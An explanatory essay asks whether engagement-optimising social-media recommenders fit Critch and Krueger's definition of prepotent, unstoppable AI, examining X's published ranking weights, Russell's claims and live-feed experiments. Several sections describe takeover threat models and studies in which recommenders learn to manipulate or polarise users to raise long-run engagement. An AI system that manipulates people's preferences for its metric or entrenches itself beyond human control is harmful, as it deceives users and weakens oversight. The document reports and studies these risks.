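# Are social-media recommendation algorithms an example of unstoppable, world-changing AI without general intelligence?

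## What is prepotent AI, and why might a recommender count as one?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as posts, videos or accounts to follow. The large social-media platforms mostly order items by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time that the software expects an item to draw from a given user. Each of these systems is narrow AI, which performs one kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to most others. A program that picks short videos well cannot drive a car or draft a contract. But recommenders reach a very large number of people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that billions of people engage with social media hundreds of times a day, which gives the companies records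 of trillions of events a week.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* compares a platform to road traffic, in which one extra road can slow traffic as a whole. It attributes the effects of platforms to the way designers, users and creators keep adapting to what emerges. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. An engineer would not find such social effects by reading a recommender's code, because nobody had to program them.

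Social-media recommendation algorithms have one modest skill, an enormous audience and effects that their makers did not plan. They raise the question of whether AI needs general intelligence, meaning the ability to reason and act across most tasks as people do, before it can change the world and become impossible for anyone to stop. The concept of prepotent AI makes this question precise by defining how large the change must be and what "stop" means.

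### The definition

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, introduced the term while surveying how technical research might lower the risk of human extinction. They call an AI system or technology prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat (currently the Earth) in a manner that meets two conditions:

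1. The transformation is at least as impactful as humanity. Its effects on the world would be at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. The transformation is unstoppable to humanity. No group of humans existing at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

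Read literally, the condition on size requires an impact as large as that of everything humans have done to the Earth, including farming, building cities, clearing forests, mining and changing the atmosphere. A technology that mattered as much as television would fall well short. The word "habitat" also suggests that a change in what people read and believe would count mainly through what it led them to do to the physical world.

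The condition on stopping includes a clause about sudden agreement, the unanimity condition, which excludes failures of coordination. Many things are hard to stop because people disagree, or because each person gains by carrying on while the others do too. Carbon emissions are a familiar case, and Critch and Krueger mention, in another context, that countries follow local economic incentives and go on emitting despite the combined danger. If everyone on Earth resolved tomorrow to stop burning coal, the burning would stop, though the consequences would be terrible, so coal burning is stoppable under the definition. The warming already under way is a separate but relevant matter, because the condition concerns a technology's impact, which may outlast the machine that caused it.

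Critch and Krueger make the same distinction between lacking a power and failing to use it when they discuss extinction. They set apart what they call extinctive AI, which would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point.

Altering the nature of a transformation, however, does not count as stopping it. Critch and Krueger allow that people might still be able to channel or direct the impact of a prepotent technology after it is deployed. A law that changes how a feed ranks posts, or a company's decision to give replies less weight than likes, would therefore not prove that humanity can stop what feeds do to the world. This rule gives some support to the case for calling recommenders prepotent, which the demanding unanimity condition makes harder to argue.

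A technology may become prepotent after its release, even if its software does not change. Critch and Krueger count the moment when that happens as a deployment of prepotent AI, because the loss of control from then on may be much the same as if the technology had been prepotent from the start. They describe how "deployment, then prepotence" could surprise developers, who may know too little about how the system relates to the world once it is in use, know enough but pay too little attention, or pay attention and still fail to work out what is coming. In a related scenario, a deployed system becomes deadly because humanity has become less able to control it, for example after a conflict that destroys resources or the ability to cooperate.

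Early ranked feeds may have been a harmless convenience, but their successors could in principle become prepotent, either because the systems grew or because societies came to depend on them. Any judgment about whether recommenders are prepotent therefore applies only to the time when it is made.

### Why narrow systems, and crowds of them, can qualify

Intelligence is not part of either condition. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could pose an extinction risk without reaching human-level ability or fully general reasoning, using a virus as an illustration. A potent virus can destroy a large organism as a side effect of breaking down its cells for material to make more virus. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is a single, specialised problem.

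The virus example shows that a narrow skill, applied at the right point, can defeat an opponent that is superior in almost every other respect. But the virus does this by copying itself faster than the body can respond, and a recommender does not spread that way. Fast replication is one of three capabilities that Critch and Krueger list as possible routes to prepotence. Another is technological autonomy, meaning the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, which a video recommender is very far from having.

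The remaining route, social acumen, is the one relevant to recommenders. It is the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually, so social prepotence need not involve a coup. To show that this is possible in principle, Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they describe as precipitated in large part by one man's highly influential use of language. The Holocaust shows that words can have vast and terrible effects. It is weaker support for the idea that a narrow system could produce them, since Hitler had a human mind, a party and eventually a state, and other people did defeat him.

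Prepotent AI can also be many machines with different purposes. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units and the people who built them cooperate, compete or ignore one another. By this definition, the recommenders of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X can count together as a single system, although rival companies run them and no one designed the whole. This matters to the case for calling recommenders prepotent because no single feed reaches everybody, and if one closed, its users could move to another.

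The most developed example in *ARCHES* of danger from many systems acting together is an economy of autonomous corporations. These firms outcompete human institutions and extend into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. Humanity then has no trade leverage left. The machine economy as a whole could be prepotent even though no single person or company was responsible for deploying it. Recommenders are far from that self-sufficient, since they depend on human attention and advertisers' money, but the example shows that prepotence may have to be judged for a group of systems as a whole.

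The more broadly we define the system, the harder it is to say what the system caused. Critch and Krueger raise a version of this problem in a footnote, where they ask whether an AI system that builds a second one has brought about the outcome if the second makes the Earth unsurvivable. They leave the exact meaning of "bring about" open. Social media already raises this problem in practice, because people write the posts, other people share them, and the recommender chooses who sees what.

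### Three terms that are easily confused with it

*Transformative AI* is the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy's term for AI whose effects on the world compare with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as transformative AI that humanity could not stop after deployment. They say that the older term corresponds "roughly" to their condition on the size of an AI's effects. The match is inexact because their condition requires effects as large as those of everything humanity has done, not just those of one revolution. An AI that remade medicine and industry would be transformative but not prepotent if people could still withdraw it and undo its effects.

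*Superintelligence* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Prepotence differs in that it describes the effects of deploying a system rather than the system's abilities. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, which would make it prepotent as well. His arguments seem to Critch and Krueger to assume that the AI approximates a rational agent pursuing goals, so they preferred a concept that would still apply if it did not.

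Finally, there is AI that humans could not survive, which *ARCHES* also calls misaligned prepotent AI. Any unsurvivable system is prepotent, but a prepotent system is not unsurvivable by definition, although Critch and Krueger think it likely would be in practice. Humans need particular air, water, temperatures and food, and most possible states of the Earth would kill them, so an unstoppable transformation would probably end in one of those states unless someone had taken great care to make it safe. Still, someone can call recommenders prepotent, meaning that they have transformed the world and that people cannot undo it, without claiming that they will kill everyone.

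### The argument about recommenders

Set out as premises, the case for treating recommenders as world-changing, unstoppable and narrow runs like this:

1. Recommenders choose much of what billions of people read and watch.
2. By doing so they have large effects on attention, opinion and politics, large enough to change the world.
3. They have no general intelligence.
4. In practice nobody can stop them, because of entrenchment: the commercial, social and political costs that keep a technology in use although someone could physically switch it off.

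If all four hold, AI without general intelligence can change the world and become practically impossible to stop. But recommenders would be prepotent only if their effects also rivaled humanity's whole impact on the Earth and they were impossible to stop even if all of humanity agreed to try.

Russell has done more than most to spread the first part of this argument. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist chosen to give the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, according to the research centre he founded (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell*, 2021). In the opening lecture, "The Biggest Event in Human History", he said that the algorithms which select social-media content are not particularly intelligent and yet have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history" (quoted in New Statesman, 2021). He had made a similar argument in his book *Human Compatible*,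 writing that the algorithms can affect the entire world because they directly influence billions of people (reproduced in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*). He also told the *Guardian* that a machine would not need to beat humans at everything to pose a serious risk, and gave social media as an example of something "unfolding now" (Davis, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’: AI starting to have big real-world impact*, 2021).

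The comparison with dictators is about who selects what people see, and it is plausible given the size of the audience alone. It is little evidence of how the selection affects people, and for that Russell relies on a further claim about how the algorithms work. He said in the lecture that the designers expected the algorithms to increase clicks by showing users more of what they already liked. Instead, he said, the algorithms learned to change users to make them more predictable, and users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable. In *Human Compatible* he listed the consequences as a resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

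Some readers who share Russell's wider concerns doubt this claim. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would reshape people's preferences in this way but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would probably be lost in the noise or be trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click. It also distinguishes introducing someone to a new video channel, which makes their next clicks easier to predict, from changing what they want, and Russell's wording conflates the two. Russell himself has been more cautious elsewhere. When the host of the World Economic Forum podcast asked him how AI drives polarisation, he answered that "we actually don't know the answer", because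 the companies keep the data to themselves and had not opened it even to Facebook's own oversight board. By its best-known advocate's own account, then, the premise about large effects is much less secure than the premise about reach.

Russell joked about stopping the algorithms by comparing them with the enchanted brooms of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which keep fetching water whatever the apprentice does. He said the algorithms do not even know that humans exist and, unlike the brooms, "cannot even protect themselves — but fortunately they have corporations for that", as Computing's *Social media* quotes from the lectures. His remark is about entrenchment, since the people in those companies protect the algorithms. In the book, he used recommenders as a warning about what comes later, not as a finished case of unstoppable AI, and invited readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm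 could do.

One can also accept that the harm is grave but reject outright the premise that recommenders can't be stopped. In *Scared about the threat of AI?*, a reply to the Reith Lectures, Dubhashi and Lappin (2021) judge an existential threat from AI unlikely and in any case far off. But they also say that social-media algorithms enable the spread of extremism and social chaos, and they call for regulation of the companies, which makes sense only if governments have some power over the feeds.

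Critch and Krueger do not claim that recommenders are prepotent, though their definition could support that claim. The sections of *ARCHES* that define prepotence never apply the word to recommenders, and the abstract presents prepotence as a property of "hypothetical AI technologies". They also state that AI deployed as of June 2020 posed no existential risk, because the systems were too limited in capability and scope. Strictly, that statement is compatible with the existence of a prepotent system that humanity could survive. But they regard prepotence itself as a source of existential risk, so it is hard to believe that they considered the recommenders of 2020 prepotent.

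When they discuss research directions, they usually mention social media as a small present-day example of a larger worry. They note that some people would have wanted a formal assessment of its impact before it spread, given its potential to affect national elections, and that many users feel distracted by it in ways they do not endorse. They also suggest that the existence of such platforms may, in a diffuse sense, already be corrupting their developers, who have a standing incentive to keep making small updates that increase engagement. They come closest to the argument that a recommender could be prepotent when they discuss a future system with much better models of people than a feed has. They write that platforms already model their users to generate addictive features, and that a sufficiently detailed model might let an AI system manipulate the whole of society towards a goal, which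 "in principle" could make it prepotent through social acumen.

Another passage in *ARCHES* fits the premise about entrenchment better than its definition of prepotent AI does. Critch and Krueger write that switching off a malfunctioning machine is a fine strategy for simple systems, but it will fail if an AI system is so embedded in key functions of society, such as food distribution, that shutting it down is no longer "politically viable". Political viability is a looser standard than the unanimity condition, because a shutdown can be politically hopeless even when people could easily carry it out if they all agreed.

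## How does an engagement-optimizing recommender work, and does it pursue a goal?

Russell's claim that the algorithms learned to change their users is partly about engineering. A feed can change people even if nothing in its design favours the change. For Russell to be right, something in how companies build, train or select recommenders has to reward the change itself.

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of how a recommender works because it has published code and the numbers that set its feed's priorities. Platforms' recommenders differ in detail, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, their similarities far outweigh their differences.

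### One request, from candidates to retraining

When a user opens the app, it requests a feed. In 2023 Twitter published an account of how its software handled these requests, which it did about five billion times a day and in less than 1.5 seconds on average. The software first picked about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. To find suitable posts from strangers, the software looked at what the user's contacts and people with similar tastes had engaged with. It also placed users and posts in some 145,000 overlapping communities, ranging from a few thousand people to hundreds of millions, and used them to match posts to users. This selection can be rough because a later stage ranks the posts.

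A neural network then estimated how likely the user was to respond to each candidate in each of ten ways, such as liking, retweeting or replying. The network had about 48 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a modern chatbot, and used thousands of features of the user, the author and the post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, most platforms base such estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behaviour is the best evidence of similarity, and platforms have a lot of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. Social-media companies also employ hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise is useful mainly for designing the apps. The recommender finds its patterns in the behavioural records, with little human theory about what makes a post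 worth seeing.

The software then combined the ten estimates into one score for each post and sorted the posts by score. It applied filters and rules for variety, then mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. In X's current system, the filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces a request through the code that X released in August 2026, counts a few thousand candidates at the start, 50 after scoring and 35 on the user's screen. The 15 extra posts allow for any that a final safety check may drop.

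The software logs each response as the user scrolls through the feed, pauses, likes a post or leaves. Twitter trained its ranking network continuously on these logs, so the model learned from users' responses to earlier feeds how to build later ones.

This loop makes the data hard to interpret. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the tenth, and engineers have to correct for this. A post that nobody sees produces no evidence, so platforms show some items partly to learn how people respond. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The Knight essay notes that such exploration may also lead users to new interests, a benign example of a feed changing what someone wants.

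Even good recommenders mostly show people posts they don't engage with. According to the Knight essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Still, the predictions are accurate enough in aggregate to find posts that will appeal to a large audience or to a small group with an unusual interest.

### The score

The step that combines the predictions is a weighted sum. For a user *u* and a post *i*,

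score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ wₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P(*a* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that user *u* takes that action on seeing post *i*, and wₐ is the action's weight. The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company set the feed's purpose by choosing the weights.

Twitter published its weights in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as the first time a major social-media platform had released its engagement formula. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, gives the same values for likes and replies.

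Suppose a recommender ranks two posts using only likes, weighted at 0.5, and replies, weighted at 13.5. The first post is a photograph of a sunset. The user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying, so it scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. The second is a rude remark about a football referee, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425. The remark ranks first, even though the user is more likely to like the photograph. Lowering the reply weight below 1.5 would reverse the order, even if the like weight, the users and the predictions stayed the same.

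Companies change these weights. Twitter kept its weights outside the main code because engineers adjust them often, and the public file had already changed once by the time the Knight Institute wrote about it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, apparently working from the file's first version, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the ratio in the later version.

Facebook's formula has the same form but also adjusts for how close the user is to the person posting. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, to favour friends and family over brands and media. The company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. The Knight essay suggests that this second change may have backfired too, since divisive posts reliably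 attract comments, but says that only further internal documents could confirm this.

### What X has published since 2023

X released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026 and a much fuller version, including the working weights, in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), lists the weights as follows.

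| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
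| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Under these weights the photograph scores 0.10 and the remark 0.17, so the remark still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. X's developers added a note to correct some readers of the code who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. If the model gave our user an unusually high 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting the remark, the remark would lose 0.117 and fall below the photograph.

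More rules adjust the score after the sum. A post from an account that the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and later ones keep less, down to 25%. If two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that this increase helps a friend's post only to the extent that the model predicts a reply.

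These rules qualify some of the publicity about the new system. PPC Land quotes X's documentation as stating that the company eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. The first statement is about features, the facts that engineers once selected for the model to use, and it may well be accurate. But people still choose and adjust the weights, discounts and bonuses. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code with the help of a chatbot, puts the weight for "not interested" at −47.52 in late September 2026 and −55.72 by early December. Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, which would stop predicted replies from counting towards their score, though he could not confirm that X had switched this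 on. His reading is unofficial, but it fits the pattern of frequent adjustment.

X has also begun to rely more on behaviour that requires no decision from the user. In 2023 the Knight Institute noted that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out predictions of how long someone would pause on a post. It approved of this because ranking by pauses favours things people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 formula gives a small weight, 0.004, to each predicted second of viewing. In October Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a candidate-gathering model that finds posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. He published the news with a chart of the daily seconds users spend on X. The company has not disclosed how much influence the new models have, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again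 To Focus on Read Time*.

Outsiders can therefore see this feed's priorities in some detail, but not everything that shapes it. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withholds the systems that use Grok, a general-purpose language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. A table of weights also can't show how years of using such feeds affect people.

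### Predicting the next action

Whether a recommender pursues a goal depends on what counts as pursuing one. A thermostat does so in a weak sense. Russell's claim concerns a stronger sense, in which the system would have to favour some recommendations because of their later effects on the user. Such behaviour could come from the model that predicts actions, from training on long-run engagement, or from the engineers who decide which version to keep.

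A prediction model on its own is the least likely source of goal-directed behavior. During training, the software compares each prediction with what the user did and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A standard penalty is −log *p* when the action happened and −log(1 − *p*) when it did not, where *p* is the predicted probability. If the user liked the post, the penalty is small for a prediction of 0.9 and large for a prediction of 0.1. The penalty does not depend on what the user will want next month. If an error in the model happened to make users more predictable, training would not reinforce it for that reason, because training treats the records as fixed facts and not as consequences of the model's outputs.

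The ranking step is also limited to the current request. It puts the highest-scoring item first without estimating how the feed will affect the next request.

Such a system can still change people through the retraining loop. If a user pauses on a few angry posts during an election, the model raises its estimate of how much the user will engage with angry posts, and the feed shows more of them. The user then has fewer chances to respond to anything else, so the next round of training confirms the estimate. If the user also grows angrier, the model will track the change accurately, and later feeds will reinforce it. The result may look planned, although the training never rewarded changing the user.

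Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Such a shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, for example by altering users' interests or driving some users away. They distinguished the shift from the incentive to produce it. In their terms, ordinary training on fixed records usually hides the incentive, because the model is not rewarded for the shift even when it causes one. But changing how people train or select the model can make the incentive take effect.

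### Training on long-run engagement

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most total reward. A recommender trained this way might maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each *r* is the engagement with one recommendation and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. Training can therefore favor a recommendation because it increases engagement with later ones, including by changing the user.

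Suppose a user clicks on 10% of balanced political posts, however many they see. They click on only 8% of partisan posts at first, but after seeing ten they develop a taste for them and click on 15% from then on. A recommender that ranks by the next click never shows a partisan post, because 8% is less than 10%, and it averages ten clicks over 100 posts. A recommender that maximizes clicks over the whole series, counting later clicks as much as early ones, does better by showing only partisan posts. It averages 14.3 clicks, with 0.8 from the first ten posts and 13.5 from the other 90. It can do this without a mind or a concept of partisanship, as long as it has enough data to learn that accepting fewer clicks at first leads to more in total.

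If we replaced the partisan posts with chess lessons, the engagement calculation would be the same, but most people would call the result a service. A long-run engagement objective combines the rewards for changing users and for serving them into a single number, so training does not distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless someone adds a term to the objective that does.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. They used causal diagrams to argue that the designs then available for such recommenders did not rule this out. They also ran a simulation with political content, in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its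 early recommendations and then serve them content that matched. Russell had said that social-media algorithms did the same thing. But the simulated users became more partisan with exposure because they were programmed to. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm will find and exploit this susceptibility if people have it. Experiments on live feeds have begun to measure how susceptible real people are.

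Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect the problem before release. They trained a model on records of users' interactions to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender not yet deployed. They then compared the predicted shifts with a set of "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would develop without interference from the system, and penalized recommenders whose predicted shifts fell outside this set. In simulated experiments, the penalized recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. This is encouraging because it suggests that the incentive to manipulate comes from the objective and that designers can remove much of it. Choosing the baseline is difficult, however, because it is far from clear what the preferences of someone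 who has used feeds since childhood would have been without them.

Platforms have used reinforcement learning on real people. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a recommender that a Google team trained this way and tested in live experiments on YouTube. The experiments measured whether the method improved recommendations, and they did not establish whether it changed what viewers wanted. Using the method on a large platform makes user tampering possible there but does not show that it happens. The likelihood of tampering depends heavily on how long a period the training rewards cover, because a system rewarded only for the rest of one session gains little from changing a user's outlook over months.

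### Engineers who keep the winner

Even when a platform uses only next-action prediction, people run a second optimization process around it. In an A/B test, engineers give a proposed change to a random sample of users and compare them with a control group. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a typical measure of success is how many people open the app on a given day. The company keeps whichever version does better and tests the next proposal against it. Software called a contextual bandit can automate part of this cycle by running such comparisons and adjusting the system based on the results.

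This kind of selection can reward changes in users that no model in the system was trained to produce. Suppose two versions of a ranker both predict the user's next action, but one happens to give people a habit of checking the app in the evening. That version will win a test that measures daily use, even if the engineers don't know why. After hundreds of such tests, the surviving system may look as though someone designed it to form habits.

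Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a toy recommender with simulated users whose interests changed with what they saw and who came back more often if the recommendations suited them. They then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. With this selection, strong learners improved their results by changing the population of simulated users. The loop resembles a company that keeps whichever version of its recommender scores best, although a company's tests are slower and its engineers also reject versions for other reasons.

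As a remedy, they proposed moving the learners between environments during training so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. A/B tests usually do the opposite, keeping each person in the same group throughout because switching would blur the effects of the two versions. Each version's results therefore include the effects of any changes it has caused in its users.

How much tests reward such changes depends on how long the tests run, and most are short. According to the Knight essay, a six-month test would usually be too slow, although platforms do run long tests for a few particularly important design decisions. A change in political outlook that increased engagement only after two years would not help a version win a two-week test, but a habit that forms in a few days might. Test results are also noisy. In the sceptical question on the Effective Altruism Forum, this noise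 was a reason to doubt that any gain from making people more predictable would be large enough to detect.

Longer tests can benefit users. In a year-long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it, a decline that a short test would have missed.

In another case, Facebook put its measure of success ahead of a stated purpose. In early 2021 it surveyed users, trained a model to recognize posts that were "bad for the world" and used it to push such posts down the feed. The first successful version suppressed objectionable material, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. The engineers knew what they were giving up. The goal was theirs and their employer's, and the ranking model had no part in the decision. This is one of the few cases where internal documents show directly what a test selected for,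 but the test concerned which posts people saw and did not measure whether their preferences changed.

Even a long A/B test can miss some effects because it assumes that one person's response doesn't depend on which version other people have. If a feed makes a whole country's politics more bitter, the control group is affected too, and the comparison shows no difference. The results can't directly favor a feed for having this effect, but engineers won't see the effect in them either.

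The three studies of incentives to change users all got their experimental results from simulations. None showed that a recommender on a live platform had learned to shift people's preferences because doing so increased engagement later, and there appears to be no public demonstration of this. One would be hard to produce, because a researcher would have to show that users changed, that the feed caused the change, and that training or testing had favoured that feed because of the change. The last step requires the company's own records of what it trained and why it kept it. Russell's account of what the algorithms learned is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about systems that optimize over long periods, or that people select over many rounds, but in the lecture he went further than the evidence by stating it as something that had already happened.

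### Generative and language-model recommenders

The descriptions so far fit a system with a small ranking network and many supporting parts. The component list X published for its older system includes separate models for predicting whether two users will interact, scoring an account's reputation and detecting abuse. In the rebuilt system, a single large model called Phoenix does most of these tasks. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X based it on the design of Grok, which Musk's company xAI develops.

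Phoenix predicts how a user will respond to a post, whereas a chatbot's transformer generates text by predicting the next word. Phoenix receives a candidate post and a record of what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and returns the probabilities of about 60 actions and quantities such as viewing time. Each post's score depends on the user's record but not on the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes. Since an update that xAI described in May 2026, the service that assembles the feed has also collected the user's followed topics, internet address, mutual follows and history of posts already served. The final step is a weighted sum, the same kind of formula that Twitter published in 2023.

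In 2025, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, introduced a recommender called OneRec, which it deployed in its main app. OneRec generates recommendations directly, producing codes that stand for videos much as a language model produces words, whereas a conventional recommender gathers candidates and then ranks them. Kuaishou's engineers also tuned OneRec using a second model that estimates how users will respond to its recommendations, so the design brings prediction and reward-based training closer together.

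Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can tell Feed and Reels in their own words what they want to see more or less of, and that recommendations respond within the same session. Language models interpret the request, and the ranking system combines it with thousands of signals from past behaviour. A user can now ask for fewer arguments about politics, but Meta has not published how much weight that request has against the user's habit of clicking on them. If the habit outweighs the request whenever the two conflict, the new control will change recommendations less than it seems to.

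These systems are still narrow. A transformer trained on clicks learns to predict clicks, so Phoenix cannot hold a conversation, although it shares an architecture with a model that can. OneRec's codes refer only to videos. Facebook's case is less clear, because the language models that interpret its users' requests have a broad command of language, and such models can often summarize a contract or write a program as well. Narrow AI is defined as AI whose skills don't transfer, so these models may not count as narrow, even though the recommender around them does one job.

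This weakens the premise that recommenders lack general intelligence, but only for the newest systems. The feeds Russell described in his 2021 lectures ran on older prediction models, so any changes they had caused by then are evidence about narrow AI. Effects that appear after 2026 will be harder to classify, because they may come partly from a component that interprets what people write.

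## What happens to people's attention and politics when the feed is changed?

Experiments on live platforms can show whether real people respond to a changed feed as the simulated users did. They work like A/B tests, but the researchers recruit volunteers and also survey them about their political attitudes.

Most researchers give the size of an effect in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. An effect of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 54th. The political outcome they measure most often is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys ask people to rate their warmth towards each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 30 has a gap of 50.

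### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known experiments came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 17 outside academics. Three of them altered feeds from late September to late December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election and its aftermath.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The same team removed reshared posts in a second experiment, which included about 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for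 about half of them, pushed down all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's political leaning.

People who received the chronological feed spent 21% less time on Facebook, according to the blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. Its author had guessed 8%, partly from a leaked report on an earlier Facebook experiment, and suspects that use kept falling over the months, which a shorter test would have missed. Some of the time went to rivals. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The other two changes had much less effect on attention. Iyer's figures imply that people without reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook, and Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference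 for the other change.

Changing the feed had large but mixed effects on what people saw. Chronological feeds on Facebook contained almost half as much uncivil content as ranked feeds, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) adds that people with chronological feeds saw more political content overall, and more from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences.

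Nyhan and colleagues first measured how one-sided Facebook feeds were across the United States. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. In the experiment, they cut the like-minded share from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants partly made up for the change by engaging with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

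Political attitudes hardly changed in any of the three experiments. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of chronological feeds on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election or political participation. Removing reshares did not measurably change polarization either, though it may have left participants knowing slightly less about the news. Nyhan and colleagues chose eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of the eight measures. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or little digital skill, and found nothing significant.

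These results count against the idea that like-minded feeds keep Americans polarized from month to month. But the changes to political content were smaller than they sound. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. The average participant with an ordinary feed saw 267 posts a day, about eight of them uncivil, and the cut in like-minded content removed roughly one of those eight. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure how those years had already affected them. In the chronological experiment, the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm continued to influence what those friends saw and shared.

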